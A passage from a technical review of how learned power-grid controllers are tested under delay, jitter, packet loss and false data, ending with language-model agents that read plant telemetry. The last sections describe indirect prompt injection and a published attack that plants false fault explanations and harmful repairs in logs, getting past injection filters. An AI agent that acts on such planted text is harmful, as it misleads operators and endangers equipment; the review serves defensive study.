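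| False timestamp | Waits 2 s, marks the reading as new | 49.98 | 49.96 | 49.94 | 49.92 |

A constant delay preserves the shape of the signal, but a varying delay (jitter) distorts it. A controller that reacts to the rate of change then receives readings in which the frequency first stops falling and then drops twice as fast as it really does. When readings arrive out of order, the frequency seems to rise twice. Discarding any reading older than the one already in use prevents these false rises.

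That rule can also shorten the effective delay. Suppose a reading is sent every second and takes between 0 and 12 seconds to arrive, with an average of 6. The newest reading to have arrived is about 4 seconds old on average, because some recent readings arrive before older ones.

*From Balance to Breach* (Öhrström, Oscarsson and colleagues, 2025) simulates a 2 MW battery that a conventional controller in the cloud uses to steady the frequency of a city drawing about 210 MW. Random delays of 0 to 12 seconds did not destabilise the system, but delays of 8 to 12 seconds sometimes did. The paper concludes that occasional long delays are harmless. That may be true, but delays in the second range are also much longer on average, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of variation from that of a longer delay. Delaying the measurements had about the same effect as delaying the commands, as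 expected in a loop where both delays add up.

Öhrström and colleagues also dropped packets at random. The frequency stayed within its normal range with up to 70% of packets lost and became unpredictable from 80%. At one reading a second, the average gap between readings is 3.3 seconds at 70% loss and 5 seconds at 80%, so heavy loss acts much like a long, irregular delay. They suggest sending readings more often to shorten the gaps. Their numbers should not be applied to a real grid, because the simulator computes the frequency directly from the ratio of production to consumption and so leaves out inertia.

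False timestamps matter only to a controller that uses them. In the table, a controller that knows its reading is 2 seconds old can extend the trend and estimate the frequency correctly. If a false timestamp makes that reading look new, the controller skips this step. If it makes a fresh reading look old, the controller extends the trend too far and corrects a fall that has not happened. Lou and colleagues' remedy would fail in the same way, since it sets the gain from the measured delay. Clocks also tend to share a time source. *Impact of integrity attacks on real-time pricing in smart grids* (2016) shows that an attacker would have to delay the signal to at least half of the customers to destabilise a market that steers demand through prices. It adds that an attacker could achieve this in a single attack by disrupting the time servers that all the meters rely on.

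### Sweeping the delay until control fails

To measure a delay margin, a tester repeats the same scenario with longer and longer delays. *Evaluation of Communication Delay Based Attack against the Smart Grid* (2020) does this on a 30-bus grid. The scenario needs a disturbance, such as a sudden change in demand, because the controller has nothing to correct when the system is steady. The tester also needs a definition of failure, such as swings that keep growing or a frequency more than 0.5 Hz from its target. Some test benches add noise or false data at the same time, which makes it harder to tell what caused a failure.

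The runs have to be long. In the simple loop with k = 0.5, a delay of 3.3 seconds is 5% over the margin, but the swings take about a minute to double, so a 30-second run could easily make the loop look stable. Even a five-minute run would have made Lou and colleagues' grid look stable with the 3-second delay and no change in demand. The steps between delays have to be small, and the sweep should continue past the first failure, since a grid may be unstable at 2 seconds and stable at 4.5. Each result holds for only one operating point. The 37-bus grid's delay margin fell by two thirds as demand rose from 600 to 1,000 MW, so a single delay margin for a controller means little unless it comes from the worst condition in which the controller will have to work.

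This experiment is necessary for a learned policy because the formula π/(2k) requires a single gain k, which a neural network doesn't have. The network may react gently to small deviations and sharply to large ones, so its margin can also depend on the size of the disturbance.

### Why delay is awkward for a learned policy

Delay violates the standard assumption that a policy can observe the current state, even when the sensors are perfect. In the two-steps-late row of the first table, the controller receives a reading of 1 at steps 2, 3 and 4. At step 2 it should remove 1, because it has not yet responded to the deviation. At step 3 it should do nothing, because it has just removed the deviation. A policy that uses only the latest reading cannot be right both times, because the same reading requires different actions.

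What separates the two cases is what the controller did in between. The usual remedy is to add the recent actions to the observation. If readings arrive d steps late, the policy receives

(s[t−d], a[t−d], …, a[t−1])

where s is the state and a the action. The old state plus everything the policy has done since then determines the current state, apart from new disturbances. In the example, the controller would add up the reading and the corrections it has already sent. The deviation would run 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and stay at zero. The correction still comes two steps late, but the swings are gone.

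The problem gets harder as the delay grows. If a policy has 20 possible actions, there are 20 possible action histories for a delay of one step, 8,000 for three steps and 3.2 million for five. A neural network does not list them all, and its inputs grow only in proportion to the delay, but it needs more varied training data to learn how each past action is still affecting the grid. The policy also cannot use its past actions to infer disturbances that sensors have measured but not yet reported. If random, independent changes in demand typically shift the frequency by 0.01 Hz per step, the policy's best estimate is typically off by about 0.03 Hz after nine steps.

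The number of steps a delay spans depends on how often the policy acts. Cui and Zhang (2022) note in *Andes_gym* that conventional automatic generation control updates every four seconds. Their learned controller on a 14-bus grid made 20 adjustments in five seconds, one every quarter of a second, so a one-second delay would span four of its actions. (The "delay" in their results refers to when training began, not to late signals.) Even with prompt data, the average final error was higher with 60 adjustments (0.0136 Hz) than with 20 (0.0046 Hz). A policy that acts less often would have fewer past actions to remember and might lose little performance.

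Jitter makes the remedy harder to apply because the number of past actions reflected in each reading varies unpredictably. The designer can hold every reading until it is as old as the slowest one, which makes the delay constant but means the policy always acts on old data. Alternatively, the policy can receive the age of each reading as another input, but this relies on accurate timestamps. Commands can also be delayed or lost, so the policy's record of what it ordered may not match what the generator has done.

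*Domain randomisation* needs neither the history nor the timestamps. During training, the simulator draws a new delay, jitter and loss rate for each run, so that the policy learns to behave acceptably across the whole range. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, says this method is widely used and needs no added memory or predictor. In the simple loop, such a policy would probably settle on a gain low enough for the longest delays, and so respond more slowly than necessary when the network is fast.

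### The 2020 wide-area damping study

An early test of a learned controller under delay concerns a faster problem than load frequency control. Generators in one region of a large grid can swing against those in another, in cycles lasting a second or more. If nothing damps the swing, the regions may fall out of step and cause a blackout. Controllers at each generator cannot always detect the motion, so a wide-area damping controller uses synchronised measurements from distant places, which take time to arrive.

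If a swing has a cycle of 2 seconds, a delay of 125 milliseconds is a sixteenth of a cycle, and a signal meant to oppose the swing loses about 8% of its effect. A delay of 600 milliseconds is more than a quarter of a cycle, so the same signal pushes with the swing and makes it larger.

Hashmy, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Wide Area Measurement System-based Low Frequency Oscillation Damping Control through Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to adjust the generators' field voltage, which affects how they swing. They took the one-way delays of common links from an earlier review:

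| Link | One-way delay (ms) |
|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | 100–150 |
| Microwave | 100–150 |
| Power line carrier | 150–350 |
| Telephone line | 200–300 |
| Satellite | 500–700 |

The delays in the simulation varied at random around values in these ranges. The main tests used a standard model with four generators in two areas, joined by two 220 km lines that carried 413 MW. Hashmy and colleagues compared the policy with two conventional controllers. One was a PID controller, which reacts to the current error, its running total and its rate of change. The other was a networked predictive controller, which estimates the delay and compensates for it with a simplified model of the grid.

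The learned policy damped the swings over every type of link. When delays were long, the PID controller failed and the predictive controller performed worse. The differences grew when solar power supplied half of the load. Over the power line carrier, both conventional controllers failed to stop the swings from growing until the generators would have fallen out of step, while the policy, retrained for this case, still damped them. Training with variable delays took more episodes than training with a constant delay.

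The study shows that a policy can learn to damp swings despite delays of several hundred milliseconds. It is weaker evidence that learning beats conventional control. The results are curves from individual simulations, without figures for how often each controller succeeded or how fast the swings decayed. With solar power, the PID controller failed to keep the grid stable even over the fastest links, which suggests that it was a weak baseline, and Hashmy and colleagues do not mention retuning it when they retrained the policy. The two conventional controllers also did worst over the power line, although the satellite link is slower. This is possible, because a grid can become stable again at longer delays, but testing a range of delays would have shown whether it was a pattern or a chance result of one run.

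The policy's observation contains no past actions or timestamps, so the policy must have learned a response that suits the typical delay. This works as long as the delay stays typical. The test delays came from the same ranges as the training delays, so the tests do not show how a policy trained for fibre would perform if it were suddenly switched to a satellite link.

### Delays that the training did not include

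Recent work has mostly widened the range of delays that a designer plans for. In *Communication-aware Wide-Area Damping Control using Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Ye and colleagues (2025) train a damping controller without estimating the delay. They limit how much its performance may vary, so that it cannot do well on average while doing very badly in a few cases. They report that this reduces the worst swings under large delays and argue that it should help as much against other communication faults and cyberattacks. The argument is reasonable for faults that resemble the bad cases in training, but an attacker may be able to find faults that do not.

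Few published studies have tested learned frequency controllers under delay, so some of the evidence must come from related problems. *Robust Remote Reinforcement Learning over Unreliable Communication Channels using Homomorphic State Encoding* (2025) tested policies on simulated pendulums and robots, with fixed delays and with delays recorded on emulated 5G equipment. A standard PPO policy got much worse under the recorded delays. A method built for unreliable links performed about as well as with perfect communication, and in most tasks variable delays harmed it no more than fixed ones. Recorded delays are a better test than delays drawn from an assumed distribution, but these were recorded on a network that was not under attack.

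*Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) shows how easily a delay test can overstate a controller's performance. In the paper, a battery smooths the power that a data centre draws, and an explicit predictor compensates for the delay. The system removed 96.1% of the fluctuations with delays of 4.5 to 5.5 milliseconds, when the predictor was set to 5.5 milliseconds, and 89.8% with delays of 19 to 21 milliseconds, when it was set to 20. The results therefore show how well the battery works when the delay is known, but not what happens if the delay jumps from 5 to 20 milliseconds while the predictor is still set to 5.5.

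To test a policy on unfamiliar delays, researchers would train it on one range and then, without retraining, test it across delays well beyond that range. For Hashmy and colleagues' problem, that could mean training on 100–150 milliseconds and testing up to 700. The test should measure how performance declines outside the training range, because operators have a chance to switch the policy off only if it gets worse slowly.

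A full sweep can still miss an attacker who times the delays. Suppose the controller from the first table removes 60% of the deviation at each step and delays can be up to two steps. With a constant two-step delay, the swings shrink by about 8% per cycle, and shorter constant delays are safer. But an attacker could deliver the reading at the peak of each swing immediately, repeat it for the next two steps, and then deliver one more reading that is two steps old. The delays are then 0, 1, 2 and 2 steps, and the pattern restarts at the next peak. The deviation goes from 1 to 0.4, −0.2, −0.8 and −1.04, and each full cycle ends about 8% larger than it began. Although the average delay is only 1.25 steps, the loop is unstable because the controller keeps receiving the peak reading after the swing has turned.

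Random jitter would rarely produce this sequence for long. A tester can search for such sequences with the method that worked on the transmission grid, training an adversary whose only choice at each step is to release a reading or hold it. The perturbation budget would then cap the age of the data and perhaps the share of readings that may be late. If the adversary breaks a policy that passed the sweep, a lower gain or a strict rule for discarding old readings may fix it. In the example, removing 50% of the deviation per step instead of 60% makes the same sequence of delays harmless.

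## Test benches that combine noise, delay, loss and false data

In a working network, sensors are noisy, a congested link can delay some packets and lose others, and an attacker may be altering some of the values at the same time. Test benches that inject several disturbances at once come closer to these conditions than tests of a single disturbance, but their results are harder to interpret because a poor score does not show which disturbance caused it.

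### The Real-World RL Suite

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Real-World RL Suite, an early general benchmark of this kind. It uses simulated robots rather than power grids. It adds each fault with a wrapper, a layer of software that alters what passes between the simulator and the policy. The table lists the faults in the combined tests and their settings at three levels of difficulty.

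| Fault | Setting | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late observations | Steps | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Late actions | Steps | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Late rewards | Steps | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Repeated actions | Steps per action | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Noise on observations | Standard deviation | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Noise on actions | Standard deviation | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Stuck sensors | Probability, duration in steps | 1%, 1 | 5%, 5 | 10%, 10 |
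| Dropped sensors | Probability, duration in steps | 1%, 1 | 5%, 5 | 10%, 10 |
| Changed body | Pole length, for example | 0.9–1.1 | 0.7–1.7 | 0.5–2.3 |
| Irrelevant inputs | Number added | 10 | 20 | 50 |

A dropped sensor reads zero. At low fault levels, stuck sensors did less harm than dropped ones, presumably because an old value is usually closer to the truth than zero.

Each input fails independently, so the same setting is harsher for a controller with more inputs. If each input has a 1% chance of dropping out at each step, a controller that balances a pole on a cart using five inputs loses at least one reading in 5% of steps. A controller for a four-legged robot with 78 inputs loses at least one in 54% of steps, and a voltage controller that reads 123 buses would lose at least one in 71%.

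Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained two standard RL algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, on four tasks. The table shows D4PG's average score, out of a possible 1,000.

| Faults | Cart and pole | Two-legged walker | Four-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| Easy | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| Medium | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1 |
| Hard | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1 |

DMPO followed much the same pattern, though its humanoid score had already dropped from 788 to 1 at the easy level.

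The faults were active during training, and the scores come from the end of it. A low score therefore means the algorithm could not learn a good policy from faulty data. The scores don't measure how much worse a policy trained on clean data would perform when faults appear, which an operator with a simulator-trained policy would want to know. The study did test this for changes to the robots' bodies, and in many cases a D4PG policy trained without faults failed completely.

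Dulac-Arnold and colleagues found the combined task surprisingly difficult, since each easy fault alone had left the algorithms close to their best performance. The faults may make each other worse, or their small losses may simply add up. The easy level has nine active faults, because its action repetition of 1 changes nothing. If each fault lowered the walker's score by a little over 5%, which could still count as close to the best, the sum would explain the whole drop of 48%. Explaining the humanoid's drop of 89% this way would require a loss of about 10% per fault, so an interaction is more likely there. The sum is hard to check because the single-fault results appear only as curves.

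When observations arrive three steps late and actions take effect three steps late, the total delay around the loop is six steps. If the loop's delay margin is between three and six steps, the controller passes the test for each delay alone but fails when the two are combined.

The hard level is too hard to be useful for comparing controllers. A sensor with a 10% chance per step of getting stuck for ten steps is stuck about half the time, and the same goes for dropouts. If the two faults occur independently, an input is free of both only about a quarter of the time, and noise is added as well. D4PG's scores hardly differ between medium and hard, since on most tasks they were already very low at medium.

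The suite leaves out several conditions that matter on a network. Its delays are constant, its sensors fail one at a time rather than in whole packets, and it includes no false values chosen to do harm. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a later, larger benchmark, *Robust Gymnasium*, which has more than sixty tasks and can disrupt observations, rewards, actions and the environment. They found significant weaknesses in every algorithm they tested, including those designed to be robust.

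### A smart-grid simulation with everything switched on

Siddique and Zafar (2025), in *An AI-Enabled Hybrid Cyber-Physical Framework for Adaptive Control in Smart Grids*, applied a similar mixture to a simulation of a standard 33-bus local power network with added solar panels, wind turbines, batteries and electric cars. Three learned controllers each propose a command, and a supervisor picks the one with the lowest immediate cost. One controller uses PPO and another a deep Q-network, as in earlier sections. The third uses adaptive dynamic programming (ADP), which learns to estimate future costs and chooses actions that keep them low.

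In slightly simplified notation, the controllers receive

s̃[k] = s[k−τ] + v[k] + a[k], with probability 0.95
s̃[k] = s[k−1], with probability 0.05

where s is the true state, τ a delay of zero to three steps, v the sensor noise and a the false data. The second line represents a lost packet. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.005 per unit for voltage and 0.02 Hz for frequency. During attack intervals, false data appears with a probability of 4% and shifts the voltage by up to 0.03 per unit and the frequency by up to 0.18 Hz. The largest shifts are therefore six to nine times the usual noise, which a simple residual check would probably catch.

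The length of the delay is unclear. The paper equates the delay range with 20–120 milliseconds but also has the sensors report once a second. If a step is one second, the longest delay is 3 seconds, 25 times the stated maximum of 120 milliseconds, and a control loop that tolerates 120 milliseconds may fail at 3 seconds.

Under this equation, losing a packet can also improve the controller's information. A packet that arrives may be three steps old, noisy and falsified, but when one is lost, the controller receives the true state from one step earlier. A real controller would have to keep the last reading it received, with all its errors. Losing a command can still do harm, because a lost PPO command becomes zero.

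Siddique and Zafar report that, over 6,000 steps, the controllers rarely had to cut customers' demand and the voltage at bus 5 stayed above 0.94 per unit. However, the paper's lower limit is 0.95. A snapshot with no attack under way shows bus 5 at 0.935 and six of the 32 listed buses outside the permitted range.

The paper claims to outperform baseline models on cost, response time, stability and resilience, but it gives no figures for any baseline. It reports costs only for its three components, about 9 for PPO and 5 to 6 for each of the others. The reported total of 18–24 is roughly the sum of the three, although the supervisor is supposed to apply only the command with the lowest cost. The results therefore don't show whether the combination outperforms any of its components or a conventional controller.

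The resilience figures have a more serious problem. The paper defines its resilience index as

R = 1 − Σ‖x − x_nom‖² / Σ‖x_nom‖²

where x is the actual state and x_nom the state in undisturbed operation. The index reportedly stayed mostly between 0.95 and 1, with dips to 0.70–0.75. But for all 32 buses in the snapshot, the printed index equals, to within rounding,

1 − 2 · (packet loss rate) − (delay in milliseconds) / 10,000

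At bus 27, for example, the loss rate is 0.0203 and the delay is 45 milliseconds, which gives the printed index of 0.955. This is the third-highest index in the snapshot, although bus 27 has the lowest voltage. The index in the snapshot therefore measures only the network's loss and delay, not how well the controllers cope with them. Siddique and Zafar may have calculated the plotted index differently, but the paper mentions no second formula.

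The test can't separate the effects of the disturbances either, because every run includes all of them. The paper attributes the dips to sudden changes in demand, clouds over the solar panels or false data, without saying which of these caused each dip. In principle, researchers could use a full log to compare steps with and without a lost packet. But a bad command can affect a battery's charge for many steps, so the harm may show up long after its cause. Nor could they use a log to learn how packet loss and false data combine, because in the equation the two never affect the same reading.

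### Eight runs instead of four

A full factorial experiment can separate the effects of the disturbances by testing every combination of them switched on and off. With three disturbances, this takes 2³ = 8 runs.

Suppose a tester subjects a frequency controller to a 2-second delay, 30% packet loss and a false offset of 20 millihertz (mHz). The controller passes if the frequency stays within 200 mHz of its target. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

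| Run | Delay | Loss | False data | Largest deviation (mHz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off | 100 |
| 2 | On | Off | Off | 110 |
| 3 | Off | On | Off | 105 |
| 4 | Off | Off | On | 120 |
| 5 | On | On | Off | 190 |
| 6 | On | Off | On | 130 |
| 7 | Off | On | On | 125 |
| 8 | On | On | On | 210 |

A tester who changes one thing at a time does only the first four runs. In those runs, delay adds 10 mHz, loss adds 5 and false data adds 20, so the tester would expect all three together to give 135 mHz, well within the limit. Combining them actually gives 210 mHz, and the controller fails.

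The other runs show that the missing 75 mHz comes from an interaction between delay and packet loss, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. The delay adds 10 mHz without packet loss and 85 mHz with it, whether or not there is false data. This could happen because the controller holds the last reading when a packet is lost, which makes readings that are already late even older. Together, the two disturbances may then exceed a delay margin that neither exceeds alone. False data adds 20 mHz in every case, so it doesn't interact with the others.

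Interactions can also reduce harm. If the packet carrying an attacker's false value is lost, the value can't mislead the controller, so packet loss may make an attack look weaker.

Doing all eight runs is also a good use of the tester's time. To find the average effect of delay, the tester compares the four runs that have it with the four that don't. If the tester instead did each of the first four runs twice, only two runs could be compared with two others, and the random error of the comparison would be about 40% larger. But the average can mislead when delay and loss interact. Here the average effect of delay is 47.5 mHz, which doesn't match its effect either with loss or without it.

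Skipping runs to save time can lead testers to blame the wrong disturbance. A common shortcut is to do only half of the runs, such as 2, 3, 4 and 8, in which each disturbance is on twice. The two runs with false data average 165 mHz and the two without it average 107.5 mHz, so false data seems to add 57.5 mHz and looks like the most harmful of the three disturbances. Its real effect is 20 mHz. The other 37.5 mHz comes from the interaction between delay and loss, which these four runs can't separate from the effect of false data.

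Each added disturbance doubles the number of combinations to test. Testing every combination of the nine faults active in the easy level of the Real-World RL Suite would take 512 settings, and each agent in that study trained for 30,000 episodes from five random starting points. A smaller plan would test each fault alone and then remove each fault in turn from the full set. With one clean run and one with all nine faults, that makes 20 settings. If the score recovers when the delay is removed from the full set but hardly fell when the delay was the only fault, the delay must be interacting with at least one other fault.

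Two levels per disturbance are not always enough, because a grid that fails at one delay can recover at a longer one. Testers should first vary each disturbance alone over a wide range, then use the results to choose levels for the combined tests. They also need to repeat each combination with new random numbers, because at 30% packet loss a single unlucky burst of lost packets could produce a difference that looks like an interaction between disturbances.

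### From software to a working plant

The same disturbances can enter a test in four main ways, which differ in realism, repeatability and risk.

| Method | What is real | Repeatability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software wrapper | The policy | Exact, with the same random numbers | None |
| Simulator joined to a network emulator | The policy and the data traffic | Good, though timing varies slightly | None to a plant |
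| Hardware-in-the-loop | Some of the control or power equipment | Limited by wear, temperature and weather | Damage to the equipment |
| Live facility | Everything | Poor | Damage, injury or loss of supply |

A software wrapper suits factorial experiments best, because the tester can repeat the same day with the same random noise and change only one setting. But it usually draws delay, loss and noise independently. On a real network, congestion increases delay and loss together, so combinations of high delay and high loss that are rare in the wrapper may be common in practice.

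A network emulator reproduces this link. It passes real packets through software that queues, delays and drops them, while another program simulates the grid. This arrangement is a form of co-simulation. The two programs have to keep the same time, and the interval at which they exchange data limits the timing detail they can represent. If they exchange values every 100 milliseconds, a network delay of 20 milliseconds will appear as either 0 or 100 milliseconds.

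Hardware-in-the-loop tests connect real equipment to a simulation. In one version, a real controller exchanges signals with a simulated plant. In another, called power hardware-in-the-loop, an amplifier supplies real machines with the voltage the simulator calculates. Rice, Kirkland and colleagues (2023) used power hardware-in-the-loop at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in *Cyber Physical Subsystems under Adverse Conditions*. They connected a four-room laboratory building, with its own chiller, fans and heaters, to a simulated grid through a 50 kVA amplifier. They recorded currents and voltages, traffic on the building's control network, and the sound of the machines.

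The building had a conventional controller. Rice and colleagues disturbed the building with unusual network traffic, repeated restarts, conflicting temperature settings, and changes in the voltage and frequency of its supply. None of their nine hypotheses involved falsified readings. The equipment behaved almost normally in every test. The most worrying result was that the current drawn by the chiller's controller briefly peaked at about twice its normal peak after abrupt voltage changes. The team could not explain some of the recorded events.

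The backup power supply for the recording instruments also tripped unexpectedly when the frequency reached the lowest test values, although these were within its rated range. The team had to shorten the tests so that the instruments wouldn't lose power. A software wrapper probably wouldn't have revealed this problem, because nobody would have thought to simulate the backup supply. Rice and colleagues now suggest testing whether an attacker could drain such supplies in data centres.

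The project also shows how slow and fragile hardware tests are. The team planned to test six kinds of equipment but tested only one. The chiller broke down for unrelated reasons, a battery's control board failed, and a new electrical connection was not approved in time. In the first trial, the team analysed the data only after all the runs were over, so it discovered faulty sensors after hours of testing. It later analysed the data while the experiments were running. Tests with deliberately corrupted data need this precaution even more, because an accidental sensor fault could easily be mistaken for an injected one.

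A factorial experiment on such a building, with eight combinations repeated five times each, would need 40 runs, or 20 days at two runs a day. The weather would change in that time, so testers should run the combinations in random order. If they did all the runs with a delay in the first ten days and all the others in the next ten, a heatwave could look like an effect of the delay. It is more practical to find the important interactions in software and then repeat only a few combinations on hardware. For example, runs 1, 2, 3 and 5 in the table above are enough to confirm the interaction between delay and loss.

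A live facility is a poor place for a first test of any of these disturbances. It is safer to let the existing controller run the plant while the learned policy receives a corrupted copy of the data and its commands are not carried out. This shows which of the policy's actions would change under real operating conditions. It can't show the resulting harm, because the plant never responds to the policy's commands, and it reveals little about delays, which do their damage through feedback. A closed-loop test on a live plant would need small disturbances, independent safety interlocks, and operators who can switch the policy off.

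### Monitoring when some of the data is private

All of these tests assume that the tester can see everything. An energy system in operation may have to detect false data with much less information, because its parts belong to different owners. *Architectures for Robust Self-Organizing Energy Systems under Information and Control Constraints* (Frost and Nieße, 2026) simulates a neighbourhood in which software agents manage wind turbines, solar panels, batteries and households. Each agent is a program that negotiates on behalf of one unit, and together the agents try to use as much of the locally generated power as possible. In the test, one compromised agent sends false power values to the others.

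The defence has two parts, an observer that watches for anomalies and a controller that reacts to them. Either can be centralised, with one for the whole neighbourhood, or decentralised, with one for each agent. In earlier work, Frost and Nieße gave the observer four levels of information:

1. Who sent a message, and when
2. Message delays and network traffic as well
3. The values in the message as well
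4. The technical limits of the sender's equipment as well

The observer was a neural network trained to reproduce normal data and flag whatever it reproduced badly. No version reliably detected the attack at the first two levels. The traffic-based detector for substations had the same weakness. Decentralised observers worked best, probably because each had to learn the behaviour of only one agent. They also protect privacy better, because the details of a household's equipment can stay in the house.

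The 2026 study adds a centralised and a decentralised controller. The centralised controller sends every agent a new list of contacts that leaves out the compromised one. The decentralised controller stops communicating with the compromised agent and warns its neighbours, which warn their own neighbours. The false data began at step 20, and the controller intervened at step 36. Between those steps, the quality of the agents' joint solution fell outside its normal range, while the time they took to reach it and the number of messages stayed normal. Both controllers returned the quality to its normal range, but only the decentralised one pushed the number of messages above its normal range.

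These results come from a single use case with one kind of attack. Frost and Nieße also proposed a controller with a central and a local level but did not test it. The test also does not show what happens after a false alarm, when the controller cuts off an honest agent and the neighbourhood may lose the use of its battery or solar panels. Noise and late messages would probably make false alarms more common.

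Adding packet loss could also change the comparison between the two controllers. Suppose there are 19 honest agents, each with four honest neighbours, and 5% of messages are lost and never resent. The centralised controller sends each agent one warning, and on average about one of the 19 doesn't receive it and continues to trust the compromised agent. The decentralised controllers send up to 76 messages, but an agent misses the warning only if all four of its neighbours' messages are lost, which happens about six times in a million. In a test with false data alone, the extra messages seem to add traffic without any benefit. Running both controllers with and without packet loss would show whether the redundancy justifies the extra traffic.

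## Language-model agents that read plant telemetry

In most of the earlier tests, the policy receives a fixed list of numbers and returns a command. A language-model agent reads and writes text, including requests to other programs, called tools. A tool may fetch a meter reading, run a power-flow calculation or operate a switch. The model reads each result before writing its next request. In *GridMind* (2025), the model plans a grid study in words, but conventional solvers calculate every number. An agent in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) disconnects a line in a simulated grid, runs the power flow, finds excessive voltage at two buses and lowers the generators' set points. In *Grid-Mind*, a paper on an agent that assesses requests to connect to the grid, Shamseldein (2026) calls the use of language models in power system operations largely unexplored.

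A language-model agent can fetch another reading if one seems odd, whereas a numeric policy has to act on the inputs its designer picked. But the agent also reads text, so an attacker can mislead it with false comments as well as false numbers. Suppose a pressure record contains the value 4.2 bar and a comment saying that the sensor reads too high and its alarms need no response. A numeric policy receives only the value, but the agent also receives the comment and may stop responding to the alarms.

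In what security researchers call indirect prompt injection, instructions in outside content influence an agent even though their source has no authority to direct it (as defined in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, 2026).

### Fifteen trials on a water tank

*Neuro-Agentic Control* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent meant to keep a tank from overflowing. The test uses recordings from SWaT, a water treatment plant built for security research, with disturbances added to the readings of one level sensor. TimesFM, a general forecasting model from Google, predicts the next 24 readings from the last 720. If the predicted peak exceeds 1,000 mm, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite receives the forecast, the recent trend and extracts from a manual, then proposes three ways to drain the tank, each with a rate and a duration.

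A program rejects proposals outside fixed limits and estimates the effect of the others with

ŷ′(t) = ŷ(t) + μ·min(t+1, d)

where ŷ is the forecast, μ the drain rate (a negative number of millimetres per step) and d the duration in steps. A drain of 20 mm per step for 10 steps lowers the forecast by 20 mm at the first step and by 200 mm from the tenth onwards. The program picks the proposal with the lowest peak. The "risk reduction" is the difference between the original peak and the new one.

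| Disturbance | Added to the readings | Trials | Forecast above 1,000 mm | Brought below 1,000 mm | Average risk reduction (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 150 mm over 20 steps | 5 | 5 | 3 | 108 |
| Slow drift | 100 mm over 100 steps | 5 | 2 | 1 | 27 |
| Noise | Random, around a rise of 80 mm over 50 steps | 5 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The successes in the table come from the trial-by-trial results and match the total of five that Gopali and colleagues report. In the body text, however, they give counts of four, two and one, which add up to seven.

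No valve opened in a plant or a simulator, so a "prevented" overflow means only that the formula brought the forecast below 1,000 mm. Gopali and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is a simplification. A more serious problem is that the study counts draining the tank as a success and leaving it alone as a failure even when the water has not risen. They describe the drift as sensor bias and the noise as sensor corruption, so in both cases the agent should leave the tank alone. Only the spikes, which they describe as a failure of the process, call for draining it.

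Gopali and colleagues also set out to measure how often the check blocks an action that would have made things worse, but they give no figure. In the eight trials with a forecast above 1,000 mm, the language model made 24 proposals. The program chose one per trial and counted the other 16 as rejected, regardless of their quality. The researchers mention that the model sometimes proposed adding water, but not how often. Their algorithm removes such proposals by checking the sign of μ before it uses the forecast. The forecast can't expose a harmful drain, because a negative μ always lowers the predicted level. It also starts from the same false readings as the agent.

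The agent responded to all five spikes and ignored four of the five noisy signals, which shows that it can do both, but five trials of each kind are too few to establish how often it would. With three successes in five, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 15% to 95%, and with one in five, from below 1% to 72%. A standard significance test gives no evidence that the agent handles spikes better than drift (p = 0.52). Gopali and colleagues report that no harmful action got through, but zero in eight is compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%. Measuring a success rate to within ten percentage points would take about 100 trials of each kind.

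The comparison with other forecasters is also weak. Two smaller neural networks, used in place of TimesFM, led to four and two successes in 15 trials. However, the network with four successes predicted only four overflows, so every overflow it predicted was dealt with. In one trial, TimesFM predicted a peak of 1,119 mm while both alternatives predicted peaks below 965 mm, and the results do not show which was right.

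The whole loop takes 1.5 to 2.5 seconds. That is fast enough for most tanks but too slow for frequency control with a battery.

### False explanations in the logs of computer systems

The tank agent received its telemetry as numbers in a fixed format, so the study did not test hidden text. The best-known evidence on hidden text comes from computer operations, where telemetry consists of logs, performance figures and records of requests. When an alarm goes off, an agent reads this telemetry, looks for the cause and suggests or carries out a repair.

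Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, showed that an outsider can mislead such agents without first breaking into the system. Logs often repeat part of what outside users have sent, so an attacker can plant a false explanation of a fault in them, together with a harmful repair that looks reasonable. The agent may adopt both. Unlike a blunt command to abandon the task, this attack leaves the agent doing its proper job but choosing the wrong repair, which might also convince a person who has to approve it.

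Pasquini and colleagues demonstrated the attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-4.1 (2025) and got past prompt-injection filters from Microsoft and Meta. Their own filter uses the fixed structure of telemetry to remove text that users can influence before the agent reads it. In their experiments, it blocked the attacks without making the agents worse at normal tasks. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) concludes more generally that telemetry is a channel an adversary can write to.

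Both models are now old, and newer ones resist the cruder attacks better. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), which studies instructions hidden in security logs, finds that production-class models have substantially reduced the danger from direct injection. That finding is less reassuring about false diagnoses, because they may contain no command for the model to refuse.

The attack only partly applies to physical plants. A pressure transmitter sends a number rather than text, and members of the public can't normally write to a plant's logs. The text a plant agent reads comes from alarm descriptions, maintenance notes, equipment names and messages from other companies, so an attacker would usually need access to one of these sources. A company that manages customers' solar panels and batteries is more exposed because much of its data passes through outside firms.

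The filter probably transfers to plants less well than the attack does. Agents in computer operations seldom need text from users to solve a problem, but a maintenance note about a stuck valve may be the most useful thing a plant agent reads. Cleaning text also does not help against false numbers, because a false reading of 4.2 bar looks the same as a true one.

### Solar telemetry and a misleading note

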